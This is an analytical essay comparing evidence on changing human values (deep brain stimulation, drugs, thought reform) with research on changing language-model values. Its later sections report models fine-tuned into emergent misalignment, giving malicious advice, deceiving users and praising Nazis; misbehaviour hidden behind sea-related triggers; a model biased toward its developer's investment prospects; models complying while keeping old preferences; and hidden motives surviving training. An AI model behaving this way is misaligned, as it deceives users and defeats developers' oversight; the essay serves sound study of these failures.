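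To treat Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually place the stimulating electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. Parts of it are also involved in emotion and thought, and current can spread into them, making some patients manic, apathetic or irritable. Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams*, report that such effects disappear when doctors change the settings, switch off the stimulator or move the electrode. They quote a patient who felt that he was no longer himself on a day when his stimulation had gone up. He preferred this to drugs, whose effects had crept up on him: "I knew what it was, so I knew it was fixable."

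The benefits can also disappear when the current is turned off. In a trial that Lauro and colleagues describe, 16 people with OCD spent three months with the current on and three months with it off, without knowing which was which. With the current on, 75% improved by at least a quarter on the Yale-Brown scale, and their symptoms returned when it went off. With the current off, 38% still improved by that much, perhaps because of hope, ordinary fluctuation or the surgery itself. Hope can account for much of the improvement seen in trials of brain stimulation. In a trial for depression, 3 of 15 patients responded to real stimulation and 2 of 14 to sham stimulation.

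The effects of stimulation also depend somewhat on its location. In a small comparison of people with OCD, one target improved mood more, and another made it easier to switch between mental tasks. Lauro's group is now developing devices that respond to the brain's own activity. In one patient, they recorded slow rhythms that appeared when something provoked the patient's symptoms, and used them to guide the stimulation. This is the most precise control of an adult's feelings that doctors have achieved, but the signal tracks distress, and researchers have found no comparable signal for honesty or loyalty.

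### What happens to Parkinson's patients

The best-known evidence that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality comes from a Norwegian study of 40 patients with Parkinson's disease. Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, gave the patients questionnaires before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients' movement improved greatly, but they scored lower on persistence, the tendency to keep going despite frustration, and on "self-transcendence", which covers spirituality and a feeling of connection with things beyond oneself. Relatives thought the patients had become more impulsive, but the patients hadn't noticed this change.

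The samples were smaller than they sound. Only 31 patients had usable scores for persistence, and only 17 had a relative who filled in the questionnaire both times. The researchers also tested 17 scores in all, so we would expect about one to change "significantly" by luck:

$$17 \times 0.05 = 0.85$$

They found three, which is more than chance would usually produce. But none passes the strictest common correction, which requires a *p*-value below 0.05/17, or about 0.003; the lowest was 0.006.

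After surgery, the patients also took about half as much dopamine medication, which makes it harder to tell what the stimulation did. The share taking dopamine agonists fell from 92.5% to 45%. Pham and colleagues reasonably argue that this should have made patients less impulsive, so the stimulation probably caused the lack of forethought. The same argument doesn't work for persistence, because cutting dopamine drugs can make people apathetic, which could explain why they gave up more easily.

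In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked Cleveland Clinic patients who were about to have surgery which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. The answers included humour, kindness, integrity and faith in God. Each patient and a care partner, usually the patient's spouse, then rated how strongly the patient showed these characteristics before surgery and 6 and 12 months later.

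On average, the ratings rose. Of the 49 patients, 23 reported a substantial increase in at least one characteristic and four reported a substantial loss. Care partners reported substantial increases for 21 patients and substantial losses for four. With so few patients, a loss rate of four in 49 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%, so a patient considering surgery can't rule out a substantial loss. But most patients clearly did not lose the characteristics they most feared losing.

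It is much less clear that the stimulation improved them. There was no comparison group, the patients had rated themselves at a low point in a long illness, and people who have agreed to brain surgery hope it was worthwhile. Their care partners, who had lived with the illness too, probably shared that hope.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Merner and colleagues asked only about characteristics that patients already valued. A man who feared losing his sense of humour might keep it but start making rash decisions, and three ratings about humour and kindness would not show the change. But some patients had named qualities such as being hard-working and conscientious, and substantial increases in these were far more common than losses. If DBS regularly undermined persistence, more of these patients should have noticed it within a year.

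### Is the personality change real?

Philosophers and ethicists have written a great deal about whether DBS threatens a patient's identity. The philosopher Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues looked for evidence and found 64 relevant papers. Of these, 21 reported a change in personality or something similar, but Gilbert's team judged that only eight gave significant evidence. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, also found little evidence that traits change.

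The effects of surgery are hard to isolate, partly because Parkinson's changes people anyway. By the estimates Wilt and colleagues cite, 30–40% of patients have depression or anxiety, and between 17% and 70% become apathetic. The disease continues to spread through the brain after surgery, while doctors keep adjusting the drugs. If a wife says her husband is a different man two years after his operation, she may be right, but the disease or the drugs may have caused the change instead of the operation.

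But the evidence is too weak to rule out change. Wilt and colleagues found only one randomised trial, and most of the studies were large enough to detect only large effects. The psychologist Cynthia Kubu worked on all three of the reassuring papers, which come from a group linked to a clinic that performs the surgery. The group's members know these patients far better than most philosophers do, but they also have an interest in a reassuring answer.

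Some of the dispute is about what counts as a change of personality. Kubu and colleagues argue that if a change goes away when doctors adjust the current, it was only a side effect. By this definition, deep brain stimulation can hardly ever change anyone's personality, because doctors can nearly always adjust the current. The definition is sensible for someone deciding whether to have the operation, but less helpful to the family of a patient who has been reckless for a year and sees no reason to have his settings changed.

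The evidence suggests that DBS makes some Parkinson's patients more impulsive or apathetic, but that the current rarely causes large, lasting changes. Sremic and colleagues still describe the effects on personality and identity as poorly understood, and note that carers often see impulsivity more clearly than patients do. A useful trial would randomly assign patients to surgery now or later, ask both patients and relatives about any changes, and check whether those changes disappear when the current is turned off.

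Hardly anyone has asked patients about their values directly. Kubu's team came closest, by asking Parkinson's patients to rank their goals, such as continuing to work or going to a grandson's football games. Most patients changed their rankings a little within three months, but they still wanted to work and be with their families. The changes were unrelated to how much surgery had helped them towards their goals. Kubu and colleagues conclude that DBS did not alter what patients valued most. That is probably right, but rankings of goals like these would reveal only large changes in values.

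### "More myself"

People with OCD who have electrodes implanted do so because they want their thoughts and feelings to change. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 of them in Amsterdam. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed as people, and one felt less like herself. One woman said that her compulsions had always come first, with her somewhere behind them, and that now it was the other way round.

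*Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (Acevedo, Castle and colleagues, 2023) reports similar accounts from six patients and six family members in Melbourne. One patient had become a volunteer and taken up boxing. Another saw hardly any change in daily life, and two of the relatives had hoped for more. The researchers chose only patients whose OCD had improved with treatment, so the interviews can't show how common such recoveries are. The Amsterdam patients had cognitive behavioural therapy along with the stimulation, so it is hard to say which treatment changed them.

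If a woman always wanted to go to birthday parties but was too frightened, DBS has removed an obstacle, and "more myself" is a fair description. But many patients fell ill as children and have no healthy adult self to compare with. De Haan and colleagues also point out that the current may affect the judgement patients use to assess its effects. Several of their patients had become more careless in general, and such people may not worry enough about whether they have changed.

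One patient, whom the researchers call Adrian, had had OCD since he was 13. He lost about 95% of his compulsions, so quickly that someone in the room pointed out the change to him within minutes. He became open and talkative, and believed he was now the man he would have been without the illness. His wife was glad that he suffered less, but she found he often behaved inappropriately with other people, and felt he was not the man she had married.

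Adrian's taste in music also changed. He had listened to the Rolling Stones and the Beatles since his youth, but after the operation he fell in love with Johnny Cash. According to a separate case report, he went back to his old favourites when the batteries in his stimulators ran down. A taste in music is minor compared with a moral conviction, but it is a preference for something in particular, not just a stronger or weaker appetite. He had not asked for this change, and his doctors had been trying to treat his OCD.

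## How far can trained models be changed, and does the change last?

Doctors can choose where to put an electrode and how much current to send, but nobody could have chosen to make Adrian love Johnny Cash's music. Developers who fine-tune a language model, by contrast, start from the answers they want it to give.

Suppose a user asks whether to take credit for a colleague's idea, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2. The developers want "no", so fine-tuning measures the error as

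$$L = -\ln p(\text{no}) = -\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6$$

At each step, gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the model's internal score for "no" and lower its score for "yes" by the same amount. These changes are proportional to the error, which is 1 minus the probability of "no" and starts at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. After many steps, the probability of "no" might reach 0.95, which leaves an error of only 0.05, so the changes are small.

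The model may learn a general tendency to be honest, a rule about colleagues, or a habit of saying "no", because this procedure doesn't specify honesty and each would reduce the error on this example equally well. Gradient descent very reliably changes an answer, but researchers have to test the model to find out what else has changed.

### Strengthening one value at a time

In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen each of Schwartz's ten values separately in three small models. They altered the models' activations, the temporary numbers a model computes while processing text, and left the weights unchanged. The effect therefore ends when the editing stops, as with deep brain stimulation.

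Researchers used pairs of matched examples to find a direction in the model's internal state that marks a given value, such as achievement. They then picked out the 3% of neurons in the middle layers whose output pointed most closely along that direction or against it. While the model wrote its answers, they multiplied each neuron's activity by 1.9 or 0.1, whichever would favour the value. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

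The test for achievement had 100 questions, such as whether Hannah should work towards becoming a partner at her firm or switch to a career that excites her. Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, favoured achievement in 6% of its answers before the editing and 52% during it. Editing more neurons raised this to 64%, but then 7% of the answers contained obvious grammatical errors.

The scoring probably exaggerates the change. Another AI model graded the answers and was told to reject any that weighed pros and cons, even if they might have favored achievement overall. Chatbots usually weigh pros and cons, so the unedited model may have scored 6% mainly because it declined to take sides. Part of the rise may be a change from balanced discussion to blunt advice.

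The editing did little damage to general ability. On MMLU, a standard exam of knowledge and reasoning, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 65.7% to 64.1% on average across the ten edits, and the other two models' scores hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning towards the same values lowered the three models' scores by 2 to 2.7 points.

It was much less specific. Yang and colleagues found that strengthening one value also strengthened others, an effect they call "value leakage". On average, targeting one value raised each of the others by about 40% as much as targeting that other value directly would have. The figure for an earlier method was 67%. Some leakage is expected, because Schwartz's theory treats neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, as related. Most of the leakage was between neighbours. But the measure counts only increases, so it would not show whether targeting achievement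 had weakened kindness.

### When a "value" is an answer to a questionnaire

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, in 625 different contexts. They converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values, then tried to change particular scores in two small models. They started by changing the prompt. If that failed, they asked the model to reason step by step, and if that also failed, they fine-tuned it.

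A prompt alone raised the power score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.44 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its other scores changed little. Its tradition score was much harder to change, and neither prompts nor fine-tuning shifted it past the researchers' threshold, which they based on typical differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues report that their method did not harm the models' general abilities.

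This result is impressive by the first two of the five tests, because the change was large and fairly specific. But the "values" in this study are only patterns of answers to a questionnaire. A person asked to answer like a ruthless executive could produce the same jump in the power score without changing at all, and a prompt does not alter the model's weights. The scores are also hard to interpret. Five AI models voted on which values each question measured, and as a result, calling friends "very important" counts towards both stimulation and conformity.

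Which values seemed easy or hard to change depended on the questions the researchers used. With a second set, prompts alone were enough for four of the five values that had seemed to need fine-tuning.

The neuron-editing experiment is slightly better in this respect, because it measured advice about particular situations instead of general opinions. Still, the model gives up nothing by recommending ambition to Hannah. More convincing evidence would come from cases where a preference affects an answer that is supposed to be about something else. The AI researcher Owain Evans describes one such case in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. His group asked Anthropic's model Claude for the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not to users who mentioned Google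 or OpenAI. A questionnaire about loyalty might not have revealed this.

### Elasticity

A model's trained values cannot fade with time the way the Peking prisoners' convictions did, because its weights stay the same until somebody changes them. But developers usually keep training a model to follow instructions, write code or serve a particular customer, and this later training could undo what they taught it earlier.

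Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that the changes made by alignment training often don't last, because of a property they called "elasticity". In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous quantity of text. Alignment training, which is meant to make the model safe and helpful, comes later and uses far less data. Elasticity has two parts. *Resistance* is a pretrained model's tendency to keep the patterns it learned in pretraining. *Rebound* is an aligned model's tendency to go back towards those patterns when someone trains it in the opposite direction, and to do so faster the more alignment training it has had.

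Their explanation relies on the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. A word to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a word to which it gives 1/8 takes three, so a model that predicts well can store text in less space. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to store a huge collection of text and a small one, it saves the most space by fitting the huge one closely. When a little new data arrives, the fit to both older collections gets worse, and Ji and colleagues derived that the damage is inversely proportional to their size:

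$$|D_{\text{pre}}| \times \Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{align}}| \times \Delta_{\text{align}}$$

Here |*D*| is the amount of data used in pretraining or alignment, and Δ is how much worse the model now fits it. With 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data would worsen 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end, where pulling on the pair mainly stretches the weak one.

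The derivation relies on strong assumptions. It treats the model as compressing all the data at once, but in practice fine-tuning comes after pretraining and usually includes none of the pretraining text. It also requires the data to follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption the authors call the main theoretical weakness of their work.

Researchers tested resistance by saving three copies of a model during fine-tuning, then training later copies to imitate earlier ones and earlier copies to imitate later ones. Going back was easier in all 27 comparisons, though in one the errors were almost equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). This fits the theory, but another possible explanation is that a model can easily return to any state it has recently left.

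To test rebound, researchers trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training were the safest at first, but during the unsafe training they lost that safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The same happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Rebound was also stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining. The trend is worrying, but the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion weights.

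### What later work found

Later researchers agree that new training erodes old training, but disagree more about why. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 ordinary, harmless instructions and answers from Dolly, a public collection. Attempts to get harmful answers out of the model succeeded 2.1% of the time before the fine-tuning and 12.7% afterwards.

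Some examples did more damage than others. When Bach and colleagues used only the examples that called for the largest weight changes, the figure rose to 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for examples that called for moderate changes. The first group also left the model's output closer to the pretrained version's, as elasticity predicts. But when the researchers checked whether these examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values, they found only modest correlations, and only in the model's last layer. They describe this as "preliminary support" for the theory.

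Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation, in which pretraining has no special pull. They split the effect of each training step into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current state. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

$$-S\,c_{+} + (1-S)\,c_{-}$$

where *S* is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, and *c*₊ and *c*₋ measure how narrow its ranges of aligned and misaligned answers are. Suppose both are 0.5. If the model gives aligned answers 90% of the time, the rebound force is −0.4, which pushes it towards misalignment. At 10%, the force is +0.4 and pushes it the other way. On this account, a very badly behaved model is as easy to disturb as a very well-behaved one.

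The formula also implies that a model rebounds more strongly if its training examples were all alike, and Huang and colleagues' experiments were consistent with this. Developers may therefore be able to make alignment last longer by using more varied examples. This would not help much if the quantity of pretraining data were the only cause of the rebound.

They also found that a model that had lost its alignment relearned it faster than it had first learned it. Some trace of the original training must have survived, even though the model's behaviour no longer showed it. This helps developers who want to restore a value. But a bad habit that has disappeared from a model's answers could also leave a trace, which may be a problem for developers who want to remove it.

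### Teaching a model compassion for animals

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse certain requests, so its erosion is weak evidence about values in the ordinary sense. Two studies that trained models on compassion for animals are more relevant. The researchers chose this value partly because developers usually ignore it, which makes the effect of the researchers' training easier to see.

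Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 invented documents, such as institutional reports, that associated good AI systems with concern for animals. None of the documents included instructions about what the model should value. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. It also showed more compassion for humans, who did not appear in the training documents. The comparison was not quite fair, because the much longer documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

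Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, then asked whether the subject of the later training matters. They took a model trained on similar documents and fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of helpful answers, from the same Dolly collection that Bach and colleagues used, and another on 5,000 programming examples. A different AI model graded all the answers:

| | Compassion for animals, in English | Compassion for animals, in other languages | General moral reasoning, in English |
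|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 60.2% | 38.6% | 58.0% |
| After training on helpful answers | 35.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% |
| After training on programming | 65.2% | 48.6% | 71.9% |

Training on helpful answers lowered the compassion score by about two fifths, although hardly any of the examples can have involved animals. Training on programming did not detectably lower the score in English. Seawell and colleagues suggest that unrelated skills interfere less with a model's values because they use different parts of the model, and they recommend programming as the safer kind of later training.

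They also trained copies by reinforcement learning, and those results cast some doubt on this advice. The average compassion score across all languages fell from a little over 40% to 15.4% with helpfulness training and 30.3% with programming training. Programming was still the less harmful of the two, but it no longer preserved the value.

It is also uncertain whether the model lost compassion in particular. After training on helpful answers, its score on the test's control questions fell by 33 points, and its general moral reasoning got worse. Bach and colleagues found that the most damaging examples in Dolly tended to be questions with very short answers. A model that has learned to answer briefly will mention fewer moral considerations, and a grader who looks for them will give it a lower score. If that is what happened, the training changed the model's style at least as much as its values,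 though its answers would be about as unhelpful either way to a user who wanted to know whether animals would suffer.

### Emergent misalignment

So far, the changes have been smaller, less specific or less lasting than the developers wanted. Training can also change far more than anyone intended. In 2025 Evans and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model began to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, deceive users and, in one example, praise the Nazis. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

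Evans's best explanation, as he tells Qureshi, is that a chatbot is a model playing a helpful assistant, and that the training changed the character. The text used in pretraining contains few people who secretly sabotage code but are otherwise kind and honest, and plenty who are generally malicious. A generally malicious character therefore fits the new examples more easily.

In another experiment, his group trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that together fit only Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler and talked about conquering territory for Germany, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. Developers who checked the examples one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

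Two other findings support the idea that the training draws on something already in the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions getting much worse answers than others. They could partly predict which questions would get worse answers by looking at the model's internal response to each one before the narrow training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that alignment fell most in the models that started out best aligned.

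But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a November 2026 paper that proposes a new set of tests, notes that researchers have studied several rival explanations with different models and training methods, so nobody can say which is right. The paper also cites evidence that measured misalignment depends heavily on which AI model grades the answers, and that the usual tests can confuse malice with a general loss of ability.

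### How common it is

The original experiment relied on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. About 20% of the answers to those questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a longer list that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model continued with "end the friendship" when trained on secure code, but wrote about tracking the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

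They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models (models whose weights anyone can download), only two, the Qwen and DeepSeek models with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one. The studies of neuron editing and compassion used models with 7 to 13 billion weights, so they could easily have missed damage that appears mainly in large models. Evans sees no sign that more capable models are immune, and he expects their misalignment to do more harm because they can carry out more complicated plans.

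Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of what it would learn about writing insecure code while it still behaved normally outside that task. Developers who save copies of the weights during training can therefore keep the last one from before the misalignment appeared. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

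That is encouraging, but developers can stop in time only if they are testing for the right kind of misbehaviour, and they would have little obvious reason to test a model for Nazi sympathies while teaching it to program. Stopping early also did not always remove the problem. When the researchers used prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, one large model whose training was stopped early behaved no worse than the copy trained on secure code, but the other behaved as badly as if it had finished the training.

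### Repairs that work only in some situations

Evans's group tried retraining the models on good examples, and also tried mixing good examples in with the bad ones from the start. The models looked almost entirely normal under ordinary tests, but they often still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on recipes that were normal except for those for fish and seafood, which contained a harmful ingredient. When a user then asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The normal recipes had taught the model to limit its harmful advice to topics involving the sea, but had not eliminated it.

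This is a failure of the fourth test, generality across situations. It is especially hard to detect because nobody would think to check whether a model is honest on land and dishonest at sea. By contrast, Kelman's students dropped their new opinions when the speaker was no longer watching, which an experimenter can test for.

Other repairs have a similar weakness. In one, called inoculation prompting, developers add an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the model has less reason to adopt a bad character. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this cut misalignment in one model from about 20% to 3%, but that suitable prompts could bring much of it back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes tests of three practical methods that made the bad behaviour rarer, though it still appeared after certain prompts, some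 of them harmless.

Starting with a better model does not prevent the problem either. Seawell and colleagues cite an experiment in which pretraining on texts about well-behaved AI lowered a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that when the same group trained four versions of a model on narrow bad behaviour, all four became broadly misaligned, including the one that had behaved best.

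Good behaviour may spread in the same way as bad behaviour. Evans expects that training a misaligned model to be ethical in one narrow area would improve it in others. But he points out that developers want very particular behaviour, such as being ethical while also doing what the user asks, and want it to be extremely reliable. A model can fall short of this in many ways. If a billion people use a chatbot, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misbehaviour would affect many of them.

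Some models have also behaved as they were trained to while keeping their earlier preferences, which is compliance in Kelman's sense. Researchers who test only the trained behaviour would count such a model as successfully retrained. Researchers have not established how common this compliance is in current models.

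## Is the difference in the mind or in the access to it?

A model that behaves as trained but keeps its old preferences is somewhat like a prisoner who confessed without changing his mind. But developers can shift a small model's answers in a few hours, whereas the officials in Peking needed years to win a handful of lasting converts. Perhaps human brains preserve values in a way that artificial networks don't, in which case the failures to change people have no bearing on AI. Perhaps values are hard to change in any mind once they have formed, and today's models are too simple to show this clearly. In that case, the human failures are a warning about more complex models. Or perhaps adults' values are no harder to change than models', and nobody has had the right tools to change them.

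### Sorting the human attempts

The human programmes differ in whether the subjects wanted to change and in whether the method worked through experience or acted physically on the brain. The table sorts five programmes by these two differences. The classification is this report's own, not a finding from any of the studies, and someone else might place the programmes differently.

| | Change through experience | Direct change to the brain |
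|---|---|---|
| Subject wanted the change | Voluntary trait change: modest gains, mostly self-reported. Conversion therapy: attraction rarely changed | DBS for OCD: relief for many patients, which faded when the current stopped |
| Subject did not want or seek it | Thought reform: many confessions, few lasting converts | Dopamine drugs for Parkinson's: strong new urges in some patients, which mostly eased at lower doses |

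Unwillingness can't be the whole explanation for why attempts to change people's values fail. If values survived mainly because people defend them, willing subjects would change far more than unwilling ones, and they don't obviously do so. Many conversion therapy patients badly wanted to change and sat through dozens of electric shocks or prayed for years, but few changed. The Parkinson's patients who began to gamble had not asked for the urge, and being ashamed of it did not make it go away.

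The direct methods often had stronger effects, which seems to support the idea that the difference is in the access. But although the drugs reached the brain, they didn't give anyone control over what the patient would want. Some patients became gamblers, which no doctor had intended.

A proper experiment would choose one target, such as how much people value security, and randomly assign people to four groups. The effect of using a direct method would then be

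$$\frac{(D_w - E_w) + (D_u - E_u)}{2}$$

where *D* and *E* are the average changes from direct methods and from experience, and *w* and *u* stand for willing and unwilling subjects. Nobody can do this subtraction with the real programmes, because their results come as points on a personality questionnaire, a share of prisoners and a share of patients with a disorder. Their targets differ too. Sexual orientation may simply be harder to change than an opinion about landlords, whoever is trying to change it and however they go about it.

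The Parkinson's patients are also hard to classify, because they agreed to take the drug but not to its effect on their desires. Cameron's patients had even less choice, and they belong in both columns because he combined drugs and shocks with recorded messages. Nobody is known to have used modern electrodes to try to install a value in an unwilling adult.

### Which human method is like fine-tuning?

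Pope counts schools and government propaganda as "training", and he would presumably say the same of thought reform. This is partly right, because a prisoner's brain changes as he learns, while a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. But the officials' methods were closer to prompting. They controlled what the prisoner saw and heard, observed his response and adjusted the next session, but they couldn't control what his brain learned from it. A man whose cellmates punished him for a feeble confession might conclude that he was guilty, that his cellmates were cruel, or that the judges liked more detail.

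Fine-tuning calculates a change that moves the model towards an answer the developers have specified, which no method used on humans does. Pope and Belrose describe this difference by saying that for AIs, "we are the innate reward system". Byrnes couldn't work out what this meant, and Belrose explains in the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that developers directly update the AI's neural circuitry. A guard who hands out blankets can't do that, because the prisoner's own brain determines how rewarding the blanket is and which of his thoughts get the credit.

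This kind of access doesn't require understanding the model. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and knowing what goes on inside it. Pope replied that this missed the point, because an optimiser that can change the weights works even if its user has no idea how the system functions. Pope is right about changing behaviour, but the gap Soares describes still matters for finding out which value the change has produced.

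A fairer comparison therefore matches thought reform with prompting, and drugs and DBS with turning a model's internal activity up or down while it runs. These pairings make people and models look more alike. A prompt can transform a model's answers, but the effect ends with the conversation. Editing neurons to strengthen one value also strengthens related values, much as a dopamine drug can produce several urges at once. Prompts and edits can still target a named value, which no drug can do. But developers' most powerful method, fine-tuning, has no human counterpart.

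The ideal test would keep the mind the same and change only the access. Sharmake Farah, who comments on AI risk, imagines a future in which many citizens are "uploads", human brains running as software. Farah thinks uploads would probably be easier to hijack than biological brains, because an attacker could keep resetting them to a known state, perhaps the most vulnerable one. Nobody has uploaded a human brain, so this is only an intuition, but the point about resets is hard to dispute, since an attacker could try thousands of arguments on the same person in the same vulnerable state, with no memory of the earlier attempts.

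### Doses, attempts and copies

Some of the human programmes may have failed because they were too small. Someone who uses a personality app for ten minutes a day over three months spends about 15 hours on it. Thought reform was much more intensive. A man of 45 who has spent three and a half years in a Peking prison, awake for 16 hours a day, has spent this share of his waking life there:

$$\frac{3.5 \times 365 \times 16}{45 \times 365 \times 16} \approx 8\%$$

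Fine-tuning is tiny by comparison. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If 5,000 fine-tuning examples average 300 tokens each, they total 1.5 million tokens, a ten-millionth of the original training. Yet that many examples cut a model's score for compassion by two fifths. So a small amount of training might explain the apps' modest results, but it can't explain why so few prisoners converted. Hours and tokens are only roughly comparable, though, because a prisoner may learn nothing from an hour in a cell, while a training example changes the weights directly.

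Developers also get more attempts. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of working, roughly the success rate of the Peking prisons on a generous reading of Schein. With 20 independent attempts, each on a fresh copy, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

An official had only one copy of each prisoner, who remembered everything that had already been tried on him.

This advantage depends on being able to recognise success. Suppose the developers' test passes every model that has really changed, but also 20% of those that haven't. If they keep trying until a model passes, the chance that it has really changed is

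$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.20} \approx 36\%$$

More attempts make it more likely that some model will pass, but they don't raise the 36%. Only a better test can do that.

The law limits experiments on people far more than experiments on models, which must have slowed research on humans. But the people who ran the Peking prisons and Cameron's wards faced few limits in practice, and they did not find a reliable method either. They also lacked today's electrodes and brain scanners, so we can't infer from their failures what an equally ruthless government could do now.

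Belrose thinks that even if developers could only use prompts, they would be better off than anyone trying to change humans, because they can run many controlled experiments on copies of an AI. Byrnes objects that some future AIs will probably keep learning while they work, as people do, so an AI that has read the morning newspaper is no longer quite the one the developers tested. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, found this too strong. If researchers had spent a year reading Sotala's mind and resetting it between experiments, Sotala argued, one newspaper would not make all their predictions worthless.

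Byrnes agrees that one newspaper would probably do no harm, but says the better comparison is with how a person's values change over years. He imagines a world where employers can clone adults. Employers could not order a ready-made expert for every job, because no catalogue would include someone who already knew about rural Florida zoning laws, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness. They would clone capable generalists and let them learn, and each clone would keep changing in its own way. Belrose answers that developers can include this learning in their experiments by letting copies learn in different environments. That would catch changes that appear quickly, but it is less reassuring about an AI that works for years in a job nobody thought to simulate.

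### Rollback and switching off

Some changes to people are reversible too, such as Adrian's new taste in music and many of the Parkinson's patients' urges. But stopping a treatment does not restore the earlier person. A man who gives up pramipexole still remembers gambling and may have learned to enjoy it. He may also go through withdrawal, and his disease has advanced since he started the drug. A lobotomy can't be reversed. Rolling a model back to a saved copy, by contrast, removes everything it has learned since, including useful skills. But rollback can't undo what the model has already done to its users, and it doesn't affect copies other people have downloaded.

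We can learn little about how firmly a model holds its values from the fact that developers can roll it back. If doctors could restore a man to his state of a week ago, he would be as stubborn as he was then. Rollback lets developers take risks, because a failed experiment wastes only time and money. A surgeon has to be cautious with every patient, which is another reason human methods have improved so slowly.

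### Can a secret desire survive training?

Pope and Belrose argue that training would tend to remove a hidden motive. If an AI were secretly planning to kill its user, gradient descent could dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something that improved the AI's performance.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes replies that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the millions of other thoughts they have in that time don't necessarily overwrite it. So the argument must fail for brains. Byrnes guesses that it fails because brains edit desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, which he considers much cruder than gradient descent. Temporal-difference learning relies on one overall signal of surprise, probably carried by dopamine cells, whereas gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every weight.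 A man who has dreamed for twenty years of leaving his family for Alaska may get very little correction from this signal, since he never goes and never experiences the cold.

This reply puzzled Belrose, who asked why we should expect the brain's reward system to overwrite all secret desires, and how we know that it isn't doing so, given that reward circuitry helps produce our desires.

The first question is a good one, because a desire that never affects what someone does loses them little reward, so reward is unlikely to remove it. But much the same is true of a model. Once it almost always gives the wanted answer, training on that example hardly changes it, whatever motive produced the answer. Pope and Belrose's argument therefore depends on the secret plan occupying circuitry that could be put to better use. That may be true of a plan that takes a lot of computation, but it is less clear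 for a simple preference that takes up almost no room.

Belrose's second question is harder to answer, because someone whose brain erased a desire at 25 may not remember having had it. We do know that some desires last, since many of the Latter-day Saints still felt same-sex attraction after trying for years to get rid of it.

Byrnes concluded only that the argument about secret plans does not apply to an AI that learns as a brain does. He found both optimistic and pessimistic accounts of language models plausible. Neither he nor Belrose showed what gradient descent does to a motive that has no effect on behaviour during training.

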